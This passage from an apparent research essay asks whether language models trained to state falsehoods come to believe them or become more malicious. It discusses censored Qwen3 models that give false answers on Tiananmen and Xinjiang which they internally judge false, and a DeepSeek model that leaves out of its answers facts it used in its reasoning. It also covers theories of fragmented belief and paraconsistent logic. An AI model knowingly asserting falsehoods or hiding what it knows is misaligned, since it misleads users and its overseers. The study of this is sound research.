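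- British people can still move freely to France for work

A model that repeats the false result without believing it might keep the true beliefs on all three, but perhaps be more malicious as a result.

This trade-off is a hypothesis, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not measure how far the false facts spread to related beliefs. They checked that the models stated the false fact. General knowledge tests showed no clear loss, but those tests include few questions about the consequences of Brexit. Both datasets included answers about consequences, so a fair comparison would need to ask about consequences that neither mentioned.

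This trade-off does not arise when the new fact is true. If a developer updates a model about a real election, the consequences are also true, and it is good for the model to learn them.

### Models trained on official falsehoods

Some publicly available models already make claims that conflict with what they have learned. Chinese developers train their models to avoid politically sensitive subjects or make false statements about them. These subjects include the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on such subjects and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model.

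The smaller model revealed 26% of the facts over ten attempts at each question. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty on unrelated subjects, it revealed 73%. The extra training contained none of the facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. But no method removed all the false answers. The researchers chose questions that the models often answered falsely, so the figures don't show how they handle Chinese politics in general.

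Two other tests suggest that the models represent their false answers as false. When the researchers presented a model's own answer as another model's, the model judged the answer's accuracy almost as well as the uncensored model did. Truth probes trained on unrelated statements also worked on the censored answers, although less well in the larger model.

A model sometimes states the truth in its reasoning but omits it from its answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that 11.1% of valid answers from a DeepSeek model contained none of the topic's keywords, even though the model had used them in its reasoning.

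Casademunt and colleagues didn't test for emergent misalignment. But Qwen3.6-27B belongs to the same family as the models they studied, and it gave few misaligned answers before Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned it. If its developers had censored it in the same way, stating some claims it disbelieves can't be enough to cause obvious misalignment. Perhaps the rest of its post-training suppressed the effect, or withholding facts affects a model differently from asserting falsehoods.

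### One web of belief or many fragments

Philosophers and psychologists have a similar disagreement about how people store beliefs. In one view, all beliefs form a single web, and a change to one leads to changes in others until they are consistent. In the other, people store beliefs in separate fragments and use only some of them at a time. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes the result as information that is available for some purposes but not others.

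Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, argue that the evidence on people favours fragmented belief. In one experiment, participants read reports about a warehouse fire, including a message that oil paint and gas cylinders had been stored there, which the next message retracted. Over 90% later recalled the correction, but 90% still mentioned the paint or gas when answering questions about the fire, for instance blaming toxic fumes on burning paint.

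Bendaña and Mandelbaum weren't writing about language models, but the two theories make different predictions about a model trained on a falsehood:

| Question | Single web | Separate fragments |
|---|---|---|
| What changes in training? | Every belief that conflicts with the falsehood | Beliefs in the fragment that the training activates |
| Does the form of the question matter? | No | Yes, the truth may reappear |
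| What if the truth and the falsehood come up together? | The conflict should already be gone | The model discards or sets aside the weaker one |
| Which beliefs are hardest to change? | Those whose loss would require the most other changes | Those stored in the most fragments |

Most of the results on form fit the fragment theory. Qwen3.6-27B stated falsehoods in its own words and picked the truth from a list. Slocum and colleagues' gravity model used the inverse-cube law in calculations but could reject it when checking a text. The censored models judged their own answers accurately when the researchers presented those answers as someone else's. But more capable models may be closer to a single web. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that question framing affects the most capable models much less.

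The evidence on the third prediction is mixed. Narrow edits often failed when reasoning models recalled conflicting facts, as the fragment theory predicts, but falsehoods taught through synthetic documents often persisted.

Critics object that describing a model's beliefs as fragmented only restates the inconsistent behaviour it is supposed to explain. The description does more if it predicts when the truth will reappear. An experimenter could have a model pick the true Brexit result from a list, then ask it an open question about the result in the same conversation. If the two beliefs were in separate fragments, bringing them together should make the model's answers more consistent.

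Neither theory predicts misalignment. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think everyone has contradictory beliefs, yet most people aren't malicious. If stating disbelieved claims does make a model malicious, I suspect this is because the training resembles lying, and models have learned from human writing what else liars tend to do. An unnoticed contradiction would then be much less harmful than a deliberate falsehood.

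### Logics that tolerate contradiction

Paraconsistent logics drop the classical rule that a contradiction implies every sentence, so they can describe a model that holds both a claim and its negation. *A survey of paraconsistent logics* (2011) mentions several theories of belief revision based on them, including one in which all the AGM postulates fail.

Coniglio and colleagues use a logic in which a believer can mark individual sentences as consistent. Writing ∘p for "p is consistent", one of its axioms is

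∘p → (p → (¬p → q))

This means that p and its negation together imply any other sentence q only if p is marked as consistent, written ∘p. A model could therefore hold both "Remain won" and "Remain did not win" without believing that Paris is in Germany, as long as it didn't also hold that "Remain won" is consistent. If a believer accepts both p and ∘p, contraction must remove ∘p before it can remove p. Coniglio and colleagues also show how to define an entrenchment ranking in this kind of logic, so a believer could revise some beliefs in an orderly way while leaving a contradiction elsewhere unresolved.

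In Coniglio and colleagues' logic, someone who believes two sentences also believes their conjunction, so the model would have to believe that Remain both won and did not win. Under the fragment theory, the model could hold both beliefs without combining them. I expect the models in *Knowingly Wrong* to reject the combined sentence, which would make fragments the better description.
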